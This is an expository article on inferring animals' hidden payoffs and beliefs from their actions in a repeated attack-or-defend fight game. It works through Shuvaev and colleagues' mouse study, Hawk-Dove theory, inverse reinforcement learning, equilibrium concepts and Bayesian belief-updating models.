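# Inferring hidden payoffs and beliefs from actions in a repeated fight game

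## The fight game and what an observer wants to learn from it

In a fight game, two players simultaneously choose whether to attack or defend. Biologists use such games to model contests between animals over food, territory or mates. When fighters meet repeatedly, an observer can record who attacked, who defended and who won, but not how much a defeat harmed the loser or how likely each fighter had thought it was to win. The inference problem is to work out these hidden payoffs and beliefs from the visible actions and outcomes.

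An animal's payoffs and beliefs are hard to distinguish because they can produce the same behaviour. An animal may back down because it expects to lose, or because losing would hurt it badly even though its chances are fair. The reason matters for predicting what it will do later. If it expected to lose, it should attack once it meets an opponent it thinks is weak, but if losing would hurt it badly, it may still hold back.

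In *A normative theory of social conflict* (NeurIPS 2023), Shuvaev, Amelchenko and colleagues attempted this inference on mice. They recorded up to 22 days of encounters per animal, then used these records to estimate the negative payoffs of defeat and of defence, and each mouse's beliefs about its own strength and its opponent's.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The fight game is a variant of the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised to study conflict between animals of the same species. Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that his 1973 paper with George Price, often cited as the source of the Hawk-Dove game, did not, strictly speaking, introduce it. That paper used computer simulation to compare a different set of strategies, including a "retaliator" that fights dangerously only if its opponent does.

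In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource. Each plays Hawk, escalating the conflict, or Dove, retreating if the other escalates. The number each player receives at the end is its payoff. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) sets the value of the resource at 1. A Hawk that meets a Dove then gets 1, and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves share the resource and get ½ each. Two Hawks fight at even odds, for an average payoff of (1 − c)/2 each, where c is the cost of fighting.

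An animal's best move depends on what it believes about its opponent only when c is larger than 1. If c is 0.5, two Hawks average 0.25, which is better than the 0 that a Dove gets against a Hawk, so Hawk is the better move whatever the opponent does. If c is 3, two Hawks average −1, so an animal does better to play Hawk if it expects Dove and to give way if it expects Hawk. In Leimar and McNamara's account, the evolutionary version of this result is that pure Hawk is stable when the benefit of winning exceeds the loss from an injury, and that otherwise the stable strategy is a random mixture of the two moves.

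The original game gives both animals the same chance of winning a fight, which real pairs rarely have. Grewal, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, let the chance of winning rise with an animal's advantage in "resource-holding potential", the biologists' term for fighting ability. They also had the same two animals meet many times. Shuvaev and colleagues kept both of these changes and altered the payoffs:

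| Own move | Opponent's move | Payoff in the Hawk-Dove game | Payoff in the fight game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack (Hawk) | Attack (Hawk) | (1 − c)/2 on average | 1 after a win, −A after a loss |
| Attack (Hawk) | Defend (Dove) | 1 | 1 |
| Defend (Dove) | Attack (Hawk) | 0 | −α |
| Defend (Dove) | Defend (Dove) | ½ | 0 |

The cost of defeat, A, is what an agent loses when it attacks and is defeated. The cost of defence, α, is what an agent loses when it defends while the other attacks. Both are in units where a victory is worth 1. Shuvaev and colleagues assumed that α is smaller than A, so an agent loses less by defending against an attack than by attacking and being defeated. A Dove loses nothing by yielding, whereas a defender in the fight game loses α when attacked. Two defenders get nothing, because no fight takes place and there is no resource for them to share.

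Nobody measured A or α in the mice, so an observer has to estimate them from behaviour. This requires an account of how payoffs and beliefs lead to a choice.

### How an agent gets from beliefs to a choice

In this invented example, the two-hypothesis agent thinks that it is either the stronger or the weaker of the pair. It wins a mutual attack with probability 0.8 if it is the stronger and 0.2 if it is the weaker. Defeat lowers its payoff by A = 3, and defence lowers it by α = 0.5.

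In this literature, a belief is the probability an agent assigns to something it cannot observe directly. Before its first fight, the agent assigns each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. Its win belief p, the probability it assigns to winning if both sides attack, is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For a mutual attack, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1. But the opponent may not attack. Suppose the agent's attack expectation q, the probability it gives to the opponent attacking, is also 0.5. Attacking then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, and defending has an expected payoff of 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.25, so attacking is better by 0.25.

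Animals don't always take the better action, so modellers usually assume softmax choice, in which the better action is more likely but not certain. If the model assumed that the agent always took the better action, it would predict an attack every time here, and a single defence would refute it. With two actions, the softmax probability of attack is 1/(1 + exp(−βa × D)), where D is the advantage of attacking in expected payoff and βa is the choice sharpness, which sets how strongly D affects the choice. At βa = 0 the agent attacks with probability 0.5, and as βa grows it gets closer to always taking the better action. With βa = 4 and D = 0.25, the agent attacks with probability 0.73.

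*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares two interpretations of the randomness in this formula. Economists assume that the agent always chooses what is best for it, but partly for reasons the observer cannot see (for a mouse, one might be a minor injury). Machine-learning researchers instead assume that the agent has a built-in preference for varying its actions. Both assumptions lead to the same formula, so the actions alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

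Now suppose that the agent and its opponent both attack, and the agent loses. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of losing under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. "I am the stronger" gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and "I am the weaker" gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the probability of being the stronger falls from 0.5 to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The win belief falls from 0.5 to 0.32. If q stays at 0.5, the probability of attack in the next fight drops from 0.73 to 0.39. The agent now leans towards defence, even though the penalty for defeat is still 3.

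The observer sees only an attack, a defeat and then a defence. The likelihood of a record under a model is the probability the model assigns to it. For the agent that learns from its defeat, the likelihood of the two actions is 0.73 × 0.61, or about 0.44. For an agent whose win belief stays at 0.5, it is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. The record is therefore a little over twice as likely if the agent learns. That is weak evidence, since an agent that never learned would still produce this pair of actions about one time in five. A long record from many animals can give stronger evidence, because many such ratios are multiplied together. Fitting a model means searching for the payoffs and belief settings that make the whole record most likely.

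### Inverse reinforcement learning

In machine learning, this kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward, such as 1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss, and finds good behaviour by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. Much of the interest in it came from robotics, where nobody knows how to write down the reward for a task like scrambling an egg well, but people can demonstrate it.

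Economists had earlier developed a similar method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that both fields use the same softmax formula, and that economists most often fit it by maximum likelihood. The largest application they know of used 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that researchers in neuroscience and psychology have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to animals and people.

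No such method can infer a payoff from a single choice. If the two-hypothesis agent attacks once, an agent with quite different payoffs might also have attacked. Even the exact probability of attack in the first fight would not be enough. Suppose one agent is undecided, with p = 0.5 and A = 3, while another is certain it is the weaker of the pair, so that p = 0.2, but loses only 1.5 if defeated. The second agent's expected payoff from a mutual attack is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −1, the same as the first agent's. If the two agents agree in everything else, both attack with probability 0.73. An observer who sees only first fights therefore cannot tell whether the loss from defeat is 3 or 1.5, however many fights they watch.

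This is a general difficulty. Rawat and Rust explain that choice probabilities reveal only differences in value between actions, and that many combinations of rewards and beliefs produce the same differences. The usual remedy is to know either the rewards or the beliefs already. Their example is professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server's payoff is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given this payoff and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, an observer can infer from where players serve how they believe each direction affects their chances.

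Nobody can supply a mouse's payoffs in this way, so Shuvaev and colleagues had to estimate its payoffs and beliefs together. In their approach, which they call inverse rational control, they assume that the animal acts sensibly given what it believes, and look for the beliefs and payoffs under which its actions make sense. Their animals fought more than once, which may help. After a defeat, the undecided agent attacks with probability 0.39, while the pessimistic agent, already certain that it is weaker, has nothing to learn and still attacks with probability 0.73. A series of fights can therefore distinguish agents that look identical in their first fight, but only if the observer correctly understands how beliefs change.

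### The mouse experiment

Shuvaev and colleagues used the chronic social conflict paradigm. According to *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens*, it used to be called the sensory contact model, because the animals can see, hear and smell each other before they can touch. Two mice of matching weight live in one cage, separated by a perforated partition. Weight is a proxy for strength, so the pair should start out roughly even. Once a day the experimenters remove the partition for 10 minutes and record what each mouse does.

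The experiment ran in stages:

- On days 1 to 3 each mouse met the same opponent. The experimenters then classed the animals as winning, losing or neutral, and withdrew the neutral ones, which had not fought.
- From then until day 20 each winner stayed in its own cage, while each loser moved every day to an unfamiliar cage with an unfamiliar winner. The experimenters no longer matched the pairs by weight.
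- On days 21 and 22 they regrouped the animals so that winners met winners and losers met losers.

The study used 202 experimental mice and 18 controls. Of the experimental mice, 88 took part for 22 days, 58 for 20 days, and 56 for only 3 or 10 days. The groups stopped at different times because the other half of the study looked for traces of the beliefs in the brain, using a method that allows only one snapshot per animal. Shuvaev and colleagues had posted a preprint under the same title in March 2023 with only 134 experimental mice, 52 of which took part for 22 days. In that version, the mice that did not fight stayed in the experiment and faced known winners. The two versions also give different estimates of the costs, so it matters which one a reader quotes.

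An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Altered Hippocampal Neurogenesis and Amygdalar Neuronal Activity in Adult Mice* (Smagin, Park and colleagues, 2015), describes the encounters in more detail. The winning male attacked, bit and chased the other. The losing male took up sideways or upright postures, withdrew, lay on its back or froze. If strong aggression lasted three minutes, the experimenters lowered the partition early to prevent wounds. The data that Shuvaev and colleagues model contain only one action ("attack" or "defend") and one outcome ("win", "lose" or "draw") for each mouse on each day.

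The pattern to explain is how mice that at first attacked each other became steady attackers and steady defenders. Smagin and colleagues found that both males were aggressive in the first encounter, but one was firmly dominant within two or three encounters. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment, winners kept attacking and losers kept defending through day 20, even though they now faced strangers of unmatched weight. When winners then met winners and losers met losers, new winners and losers emerged within two days.

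The design explains some of this steadiness. Between days 4 and 20, winners met only mice that were already defending themselves, and losers met only practised attackers, so neither had much occasion to behave differently. The pattern also leaves out the animals that would not fight. In the 2015 study, 67% to 95% of males showed aggression, depending on the strain. The first three days and the last two are more informative, because opponents started on roughly equal terms and then diverged.

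### Why the split raises the question of learning

Suppose first that both mice knew exactly how strong they and their opponents were. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that, for most values of the costs, the best policy would then be to attack any opponent that is weaker or equally strong. Two equally strong mice would attack each other every day, while in an unequal pair the stronger mouse would attack and the weaker one would defend from the first encounter. Neither case matches a pair in which both mice attack at first and one ends up defending.

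Uncertainty alone does not fix this. In a static belief model, the agent may be unsure of its strength, but its beliefs stay the same throughout the series of fights, so its probability of attacking a given opponent is the same on day 3 as on day 1. Some agents would still attack on day 1 and defend on day 3 because softmax choice is random. But about as many should switch the other way, and earlier defeats should not predict which agents switch.

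In an updating belief model, the agent revises its beliefs after each fight, which is enough to explain the split. If two identical, undecided copies of the two-hypothesis agent fight once and chance decides the winner, the loser's probability of attack falls from 0.73 to 0.39, as before. The winner's win belief rises to 0.68 and its probability of attack to 0.92. Theoretical work on repeated Hawk-Dove games is consistent with this account. In simulations by Hall and colleagues, the most successful strategies for animals that started out ignorant of their relative strength involved fighting for a limited period to find out, then settling into a stable relationship without fights.

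The payoffs may also change, so updated beliefs are not the only possible explanation. Smagin and colleagues describe mice with a long record of victories that attack much heavier males, females, juveniles and opponents that are plainly submitting. After two or three weeks without fights, these mice are more aggressive than before. It is hard to see how a break from fighting would raise a mouse's estimate of its own strength. A growing appetite for winning, which would be a change in payoff, fits better. A model with fixed payoffs cannot represent this change and would have to attribute the extra aggression to beliefs.

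Researchers also disagree about whether animals follow Bayes' rule. Hall and colleagues read the literature as showing that vertebrate behaviour, especially foraging, is consistent with it. Leimar and McNamara think organisms are unlikely to be fully Bayesian in many social situations, and they favour simpler learning rules that do reasonably well in a complicated world. So even if updating models do best in the comparison, the animals may be using a cruder process that shifts behaviour in the same direction.

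The choice between static and updating beliefs also affects the payoffs that an observer infers. After its defeat, the two-hypothesis agent attacks with probability 0.39. An observer who wrongly keeps the agent's win belief fixed at 0.5 can match that probability exactly only by overestimating the penalty for defeat as 4.44, when its true value is 3.

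## Writing the payoffs as unknowns and deriving when an agent attacks

In the two-hypothesis example, the penalties for defeat and defence were known numbers. An observer of real fighters has to treat them as unknowns, A and α, and work out how an agent's choice depends on them.

### The payoff table and its units

| | Opponent attacks | Opponent defends |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent attacks** | 1 with probability p, −A with probability 1 − p | 1 |
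| **Agent defends** | −α | 0 |

An agent that attacks a defender always wins. If both attack, the agent's expected payoff is p − A(1 − p), which equals (1 + A)p − A.

The payoffs of 1 for victory and 0 for mutual defence are conventions that fix the unit and zero point of the scale on which the other two payoffs are measured. An agent only compares attacking with defending, so adding 5 to every payoff would not change its choice. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) includes an arbitrary constant in every Hawk-Dove payoff, which drops out of the comparison. Doubling every payoff doubles the advantage of attacking, D, but halving the choice sharpness βa cancels this, because the softmax formula depends only on the product of βa and D. A cost of defeat of 3 with βa = 4 therefore predicts the same actions as a cost of 6 with βa = 2, if the other payoffs also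 double.

Setting the value of victory to 1 assumes that winning is worth something. In their 2023 preprint, Shuvaev and colleagues also considered the case where victory is worth nothing. An agent would then have no reason to attack a defender, and they conclude that neither side would ever attack. The mice did attack, which rules out this case.

It is less obvious that a victory should be worth the same whether or not the opponent fights back. In Hall and colleagues' model, fighting reduces the winner's payoff too, by 0.1 in their simulations. If the same is true of mice and the observer leaves this reduction out, the best-fitting A and α will both be 0.1 too low, but the model will predict every action just as well.

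### When attacking pays

The agent expects its opponent to attack with probability q. Its expected payoffs are then:

- from attacking, q[(1 + A)p − A] + (1 − q)
- from defending, −qα

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of attacking:

D = 1 + q[α − (1 + A)(1 − p)]

The 1 is what an attacker gains over a defender when the opponent defends. The bracket is the correction if the opponent attacks. In that case the agent loses with probability 1 − p, which turns a payoff of 1 into −A, a drop of 1 + A. But by attacking, it avoids the α it would have lost by defending.

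If the opponent is certain to defend, q = 0 and D = 1, so even a very weak agent does better to attack. If the opponent is certain to attack, q = 1, and attacking is better only if

p > (A − α)/(1 + A)

For the two-hypothesis agent, with A = 3 and α = 0.5, this threshold is 2.5/4 = 0.625. Before its first fight, the agent's win belief is 0.5, so it should defend against an opponent that is certain to attack. In that case D is −0.5, and with βa = 4 the agent attacks with probability 0.12. If the opponent is certain to defend, the agent attacks with probability 0.98.

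For opponents in between, D is zero when q = 1/[(1 + A)(1 − p) − α]. The undecided agent leans towards attack when q is below 0.67. After a defeat lowers its win belief to 0.32, it does so only when q is below 0.45, which is why an opponent that attacks half the time was worth attacking before the defeat but not after.

A higher cost of defeat raises the threshold and a higher cost of defence lowers it, so the two can offset each other. Shuvaev and colleagues estimated A = 10 and α = 3, which gives a threshold of 7/11, or about 0.64. This is almost the same as the two-hypothesis agent's threshold, although both costs are several times larger.

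### Predicting what the opponent will do

The attack rule needs a value for q. An agent could simply count how often its opponents have attacked. Shuvaev and colleagues instead assume that it works out what a sensible opponent would do. They start with two agents that know both strengths, and only afterwards bring in uncertainty about strength, through the agents' beliefs. For the case with known strengths, the procedure is:

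1. Give each agent a fixed strength from 1 to 20.
2. Turn the two strengths into a chance of winning a mutual attack, 1/(1 + exp(−βo × (own strength − opponent's strength))). Here βo is the outcome confidence, which sets how strongly a difference in strength decides the fight. With βo = 1, an agent that is one step stronger wins 73% of the time. With βo = 6, their published estimate, it wins 99.8% of the time.
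3. Check the four combinations of attack and defence for pure Nash equilibria. These are combinations of definite moves in which neither agent would gain by switching alone.
4. If there is more than one such equilibrium, average each agent's probability of attack over them.

The attack rule determines which equilibria this search will find. Mutual defence is never an equilibrium, because either agent would gain 1 by attacking. Mutual attack is an equilibrium only if both agents' chances of winning are above the threshold. These chances add up to 1, so the threshold must be below one half, which requires A < 1 + 2α. A = 10 and α = 3 don't meet this condition, so in every equilibrium one agent attacks and the other defends. If the stronger agent wins more than 64% of mutual attacks, it must be the attacker. If the agents are more evenly matched, either can be the attacker, and averaging over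 the two equilibria gives each agent a 0.5 probability of attacking.

This is how Shuvaev and colleagues arrived at the policy of attacking any opponent of equal or lower strength, which holds for most values of α and βo. So many values give the same policy because strengths come in whole steps. With A = 10 and α = 3, a one-step difference in strength determines who attacks once βo is above about 0.56.

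However, this policy is misleading for opponents of equal strength. With these payoffs, an agent facing an equally strong attacker expects (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 if it attacks and −3 if it defends. The calculated policy for equals is to attack with probability 0.5, which is the average of an equilibrium where the agent attacks and one where it defends. If two informed equals followed this policy independently, both would attack in only a quarter of their encounters. They would attack each other every time only if A were below 1 + 2α.

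Shuvaev and colleagues call the averaging an approximation. They suggest it would be better to weight each equilibrium by the range of starting points from which gradual adjustment leads to it. The weights would stay the same for equally strong fighters, by symmetry. If the fighters were slightly unequal, the equilibrium in which the stronger one attacks would get more weight.

### Mixed strategies

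An agent follows a mixed strategy if it attacks with some probability between 0 and 1. For two equals with A = 10 and α = 3, the advantage of attacking is D = 1 − 2.5q, which is zero at q = 0.4. If both attack with probability 0.4, neither can gain by changing its strategy, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. Shuvaev and colleagues included equilibria of this kind in their average in the preprint but left them out in the published version, arguing that agents adjusting their behaviour would never settle there.

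They assume that each agent gradually changes its probability of attack to raise its expected payoff. Suppose one agent starts at 0.41 and the other at 0.39. For the first, D = 1 − 2.5 × 0.39 = 0.025, so it attacks more. For the second, D = 1 − 2.5 × 0.41 = −0.025, so it attacks less. Each change gives the other agent more reason to continue, until one always attacks and the other always defends. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point. If both probabilities rise or fall together, they return to it, but any difference between them grows.

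This is correct, but it shows only that one equilibrium is unstable when two particular agents keep adjusting to each other. It does not support the conclusion Shuvaev and colleagues draw, that mixed strategies are infeasible. The same equilibrium is stable in a single population where everyone meets everyone else. When too many animals attack, attacking has a lower payoff than defending and becomes rarer, and no animal has a fixed partner against whom it could settle into a role.

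Oprea and colleagues tested this with students in eight laboratory sessions, most with 12 participants. The students played a Hawk-Dove game whose mixed equilibrium is to play Hawk two thirds of the time, and they could change their move at any moment during each two-minute period. In half of the periods each player faced all the others, and in the other half each faced only the members of an opposing group. The experimenters never told them which arrangement applied. When everyone faced everyone, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. With two groups, the same people moved clearly towards an equilibrium in which one group plays Hawk and the other plays Dove, even though the Dove group earns only 3 there and the Hawk group earns 15.

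The mice met the same opponent on the first three days, which resembles the two-group arrangement and supports leaving out the mixed equilibrium. But three encounters are very few for gradual adjustment. Oprea and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Friedman, two-group play came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases, even with 10 to 16 repetitions of each game.

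The mice may also have inherited their policy instead of working it out during the experiment, in which case the single-population result applies. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) shows that the mixed strategy stops being stable once the contestants can recognise a difference between them, such as who is larger. A rule like "attack if larger, retreat if smaller" can then replace it. If neither animal can tell which is larger, the size difference cannot affect their choices. Two weight-matched strangers on the first day are close to that situation.

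A better reason to distrust the mixed equilibrium is that the weaker of two unequal fighters can attack more often. If one fighter wins 60% of mutual attacks, the stronger attacks with probability 0.28 and the weaker with probability 0.71. This happens because each fighter's probability has to make the other indifferent between its two moves, and a stronger opponent is indifferent only if it faces more frequent attacks. Maynard Smith and Parker call it "paradoxical" when the weaker contestant persists and the stronger retreats, and think such outcomes are unlikely in nature. The published procedure does not entirely avoid them, because for this pair it gives equal weight to the pure equilibrium in which the weaker fighter attacks and the one in which the stronger does.

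Leaving out the mixed equilibrium makes little difference to the mouse model. For equals with A = 10 and α = 3, including it would lower the average probability of attack from 0.5 to 0.47. When βo is as high as 6, only exact equals have more than one equilibrium.

### When both sides choose noisily

A more serious inconsistency is that the agent makes softmax choices, so it sometimes takes the worse action, but it predicts its opponent's move from a policy with no such errors. For example, if two informed equals have A = 10, α = 3 and βa = 3, each expects the other to attack with probability 0.5. This makes D = −0.25, so each actually attacks with probability 0.32.

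In a quantal response equilibrium, both sides choose noisily and both expect the other to do so. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the idea and fitted it to several sets of experimental data by maximum likelihood. For the two equals, it requires a probability of attack that reproduces itself:

q = 1/(1 + exp(−βa × (1 − 2.5q)))

With βa = 3 the solution is q = 0.43. An agent that expects this from its opponent will attack with probability 0.43 itself.

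The equal pair also has two lopsided solutions, in which one fighter attacks with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.02, so the modeller still has to choose between equilibria. When one fighter wins 60% of mutual attacks, the only solution has the stronger fighter attacking with probability 0.95 and the weaker almost never attacking. The paradoxical equilibrium disappears, so the modeller doesn't need to average over equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey show that, in almost all games, the softmax version of their equilibrium selects one Nash equilibrium as the noise shrinks to zero.

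In a quantal response equilibrium, the logarithm of the odds of attacking is βa × D, which is linear in the payoffs if the opponent's behaviour is known. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to recover payoffs from observed choices. Its results cover zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They do not carry over directly to the fight game, because a mutual attack gives the two fighters 1 and −A, which add up to zero only if A is 1.

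The main objection is that the idea can explain too much. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that it can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any game of this type, unless the modeller adds further assumptions about the random influences on choice. Without such assumptions, a good fit is no evidence for the model. The softmax formula adds one, which implies, for example, that an agent takes the better action more than half the time. But a modeller who relies on the formula should have a reason to believe it beyond convenience.

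The pure-equilibrium procedure does not require the animal to anticipate how error-prone its opponent is, and it predicts nearly the same behaviour as the quantal response equilibrium when one fighter is clearly stronger. The two differ for evenly matched fighters. There the quantal response equilibrium seems preferable because the agents' expectations of each other match how they act. Shuvaev and colleagues did not include this equilibrium among the models they compared.

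### Deciding before the fight or during it

All of this assumes that an agent chooses once, before the encounter, and keeps to its choice, which Shuvaev and colleagues call a fixed policy. The mice had 10 minutes together, so they could have changed their minds. Under the alternative, a flexible policy, each animal watches the other and adjusts until neither wants to change.

The two policies can lead to different records when two undecided copies of the two-hypothesis agent meet. Under a fixed policy, each attacks with probability 0.73, as before, so they will often fight. Under a flexible policy, an agent that sees its opponent attacking can raise its probability of that attack from 0.5 to 1. Its win belief is below the threshold of 0.625, so it now does better to defend. Mutual attack therefore cannot last, because one of the agents will switch to defending.

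To model the flexible policy, Shuvaev and colleagues calculate each mouse's expected payoff from a mutual attack, using that mouse's beliefs about both animals' strengths. They then search for pure equilibria of the resulting game. The mice can see each other's actions, so this version leaves out their beliefs about what the opponent believes.

On mice not used for fitting, the fixed policy fitted better than the flexible version, giving each animal's record about 1.3 times the probability on average. This difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. Shuvaev and colleagues add that the result agrees with what they saw in individual encounters, and they suggest further experiments to check it.

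This comparison does not isolate the effect of flexibility, because the flexible version also lacks beliefs about the opponent's beliefs. Removing those beliefs while keeping the policy fixed worsened predictions for the new mice more, by a factor of about 1.6. So of the two versions without these beliefs, the flexible one predicted the new mice better, though the order was reversed for the mice used for fitting. A fairer test would compare fixed and flexible policies that use the same kinds of belief.

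At least one other species, the fruit fly, does seem to decide during the fight. *Neural circuits regulating social dominance implement a strategy* (Ventimiglia, Chamiec-Case and colleagues, 2026) identified a neural circuit that controls when a fighting male flees. Activating the circuit made flies give up quickly, and silencing it disrupted the onset of defeat. Flies fled at random times, but the timing followed a pattern that game theory predicts. Hunger shifted the timing, as expected if the value of winning affects how long a fly persists. This is evidence for both mixed and flexible strategies, although flies may not be a good guide to mice.

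If mice also give up partway through a fight, A, the harm from defeat, becomes harder to interpret. The records contain one action per mouse per day, so a mouse that attacks briefly and then retreats may be recorded as having attacked and lost, just like one that fights to the end and loses. The estimate of A would then average mild and severe defeats together, and would depend partly on how soon the mice chose to stop.

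## Specifying beliefs that stay fixed and beliefs that update

The attack rule turns a win belief p and an attack expectation q into a probability of attack. To apply it to a series of fights, an observer also needs to know what determines p and q before the first fight, and whether and how each fight changes them. Some candidate models keep the beliefs fixed, others update them after every fight, and one has no beliefs.

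### The first update of the two-hypothesis agent

The two-hypothesis agent is the simplest updating model. From here on, it wins a mutual attack with probability 0.9 if it is the stronger of the pair and 0.1 if it is the weaker, and it initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. The payoff parameters are still A = 3 and α = 0.5, but the choice sharpness βa is now 2. The opponent is certain to attack, so q = 1 and only the agent's belief about winning can change its behaviour.

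Before the first fight, the win belief p is still 0.5. Against an opponent who is certain to attack, the advantage of attacking is 4p − 2.5 = −0.5, so the agent attacks with probability 0.27.

Suppose it attacks and loses. Under Bayes' rule, its probability of being the stronger should fall from 0.5 to 0.1. How far the agent actually moves depends on its learning rate ε, the share of the full Bayesian revision that it makes. With ε = 0.8, its new probability of being the stronger is

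0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

The win belief is then 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.244. Repeating the calculation for other results gives:

| Fights so far | Probability of being the stronger | Win belief | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Defeat | 0.18 | 0.244 | 0.05 |
| Victory | 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.74 |
| Defeat, defeat | 0.06 | 0.144 | 0.02 |
| Defeat, victory | 0.57 | 0.554 | 0.36 |
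| Victory, defeat | 0.43 | 0.446 | 0.19 |

A full Bayesian, with a learning rate ε of 1, gives every fight the same weight, so a defeat and a victory cancel out in either order. When ε is below 1, the latest fight counts for more. Shuvaev and colleagues estimated ε at 0.8 ± 0.2 in the published paper and 1.0 ± 0.1 in the preprint, so it is unclear whether the order of fights mattered to the mice in this way.

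A learning rate below 1 also allows for an animal that is only roughly Bayesian. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) review models of this kind for human players in *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*. They note that the Bayesian approach does not require strictly optimal inference, and that approximate inference can also account for people's decisions.

### Initial beliefs from body weight

Shuvaev and colleagues' model replaces the two hypotheses with 20 possible strengths. A belief about one animal is then a list of 20 probabilities that add up to 1. Before any fights, the model builds each list from the animal's body weight:

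1. Subtract 15 g from the weight, so that it falls on the scale from 1 to 20. One step of strength then corresponds to 1 g.
2. For each strength, take the height of a normal curve centred on that strength, at the point where the animal's weight falls. The standard deviation σ of the curve is the uncertainty in the estimate.
3. Multiply by how common that strength is in the population, using a normal curve fitted to the weights of all the mice.
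4. Rescale the 20 results so that they add up to 1.

σ1 is a mouse's uncertainty about its own strength, and σ2 is its uncertainty about its opponent's. Shuvaev and colleagues expected mice to know their own strength better, and their published estimates are 3 g for σ1 and 10 g for σ2.

To see the effect of this difference, suppose the mice weigh 25 g on average, with a standard deviation of 3 g (both numbers are invented). Two 28 g mice meet. Their weight corresponds to a strength of 13, and the population average is 10. Each mouse's estimate of its own strength centres on 11.5, halfway between 10 and 13. Its estimate of its opponent's strength centres on about 10.2, because with an uncertainty of 10 g the opponent's weight has little effect on the estimate. Each mouse therefore thinks it is probably the stronger, and if strength almost always decides the fight, each has a win belief of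 about 0.64.

Two 22 g mice would each put their chance of winning at about 0.36, because each is lighter than the average mouse it compares itself to. So the model predicts that heavy pairs start bolder than light pairs, even though the experimenters matched the weights within each pair.

Two control models test whether weight matters. One shuffles the weights among the mice before building the beliefs. The other keeps the correct weights but doubles the standard deviation of the population curve, so that unusual strengths seem more likely.

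### Revising beliefs about strength

After each encounter, a mouse in the model knows the outcome and what its opponent did. To update the belief about its own strength, it calculates how likely the outcome would be for each strength it might have, averaging over its opponent's possible strengths. It multiplies each likelihood by the old probability of that strength, then rescales the results so they sum to one. It updates its belief about the opponent in the same way, with the roles reversed. The model then blends the new probabilities with the old ones using the learning rate, as it did for the two-hypothesis agent.

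An implementation should use Shuvaev and colleagues' final formula, which weights the unknown strengths by the beliefs when summing over them. An intermediate step in their derivation omits these weights.

The model keeps a separate list of probabilities for each animal's strength. This is a simplification, because a defeat is mainly evidence about which animal is stronger, and separate lists can't represent a belief like "whatever my strength is, my opponent's is probably higher". To capture that belief, a full Bayesian would keep a single table with a probability for every pair of strengths.

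The formula also implies that a mouse with both primary and secondary beliefs learns about strength only when both sides attack. An attacker always beats a defender, so that outcome is no evidence about strength. A mouse that always defends therefore never finds out whether it could have won.

This can leave a strong animal stuck with the belief that it is weak. Suppose the two-hypothesis agent is the stronger animal but loses its first fight by bad luck. It now attacks with probability 0.05, so on average it takes about 22 more encounters before it attacks again and has a chance to correct that belief.

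### Beliefs about what the opponent believes

In the 1-ToM model, a mouse has four lists. Two are primary beliefs, about its own strength and its opponent's. The other two are secondary beliefs, about what the opponent believes each mouse's strength is. The mouse gets its win belief p from the primary beliefs and its attack expectation q from the secondary beliefs.

To find q, the mouse considers every pair of strengths that the opponent might have in mind, looks up the equilibrium policy for an animal with those strengths, and averages the results. The lookup uses the opponent's estimate of its own strength as "own strength".

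The secondary beliefs start from the same weights as the primary ones, but with an uncertainty of √(σ1² + σ2²), or 10.4 g with the published values. The preprint used σ1 + σ2 instead. The square root is the right formula if the two errors are independent, because their variances then add.

Shuvaev and colleagues also blur the policy table by this amount, because the opponent acts on a range of possible strengths rather than a single value. The blur is large for a scale of 20. In the equilibrium policy, an opponent that thinks itself five steps stronger attacks every time. After blurring, a mouse would expect that opponent to attack with a probability of only about 0.63, ignoring the ends of the scale.

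The mouse updates its secondary beliefs based on the opponent's actions. If the opponent attacks, the mouse shifts towards thinking that the opponent considers itself the stronger. In a similar example from Yuan and colleagues, a player gives a probability of 0.8 to its partner being a cooperative type, who defects 30% of the time, and 0.2 to its being the other type, who defects 70% of the time. After seeing one defection, the player lowers the 0.8 to 0.63. A single attack is about equally weak evidence for the mouse because the policy table is blurred.

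A 0-ToM agent has only the primary beliefs and assumes that its opponent acts on the same beliefs. If it thinks it is stronger, it expects the opponent to agree and to defend. A 1-ToM agent can think "I am stronger, but my opponent doesn't know it and will attack me anyway".

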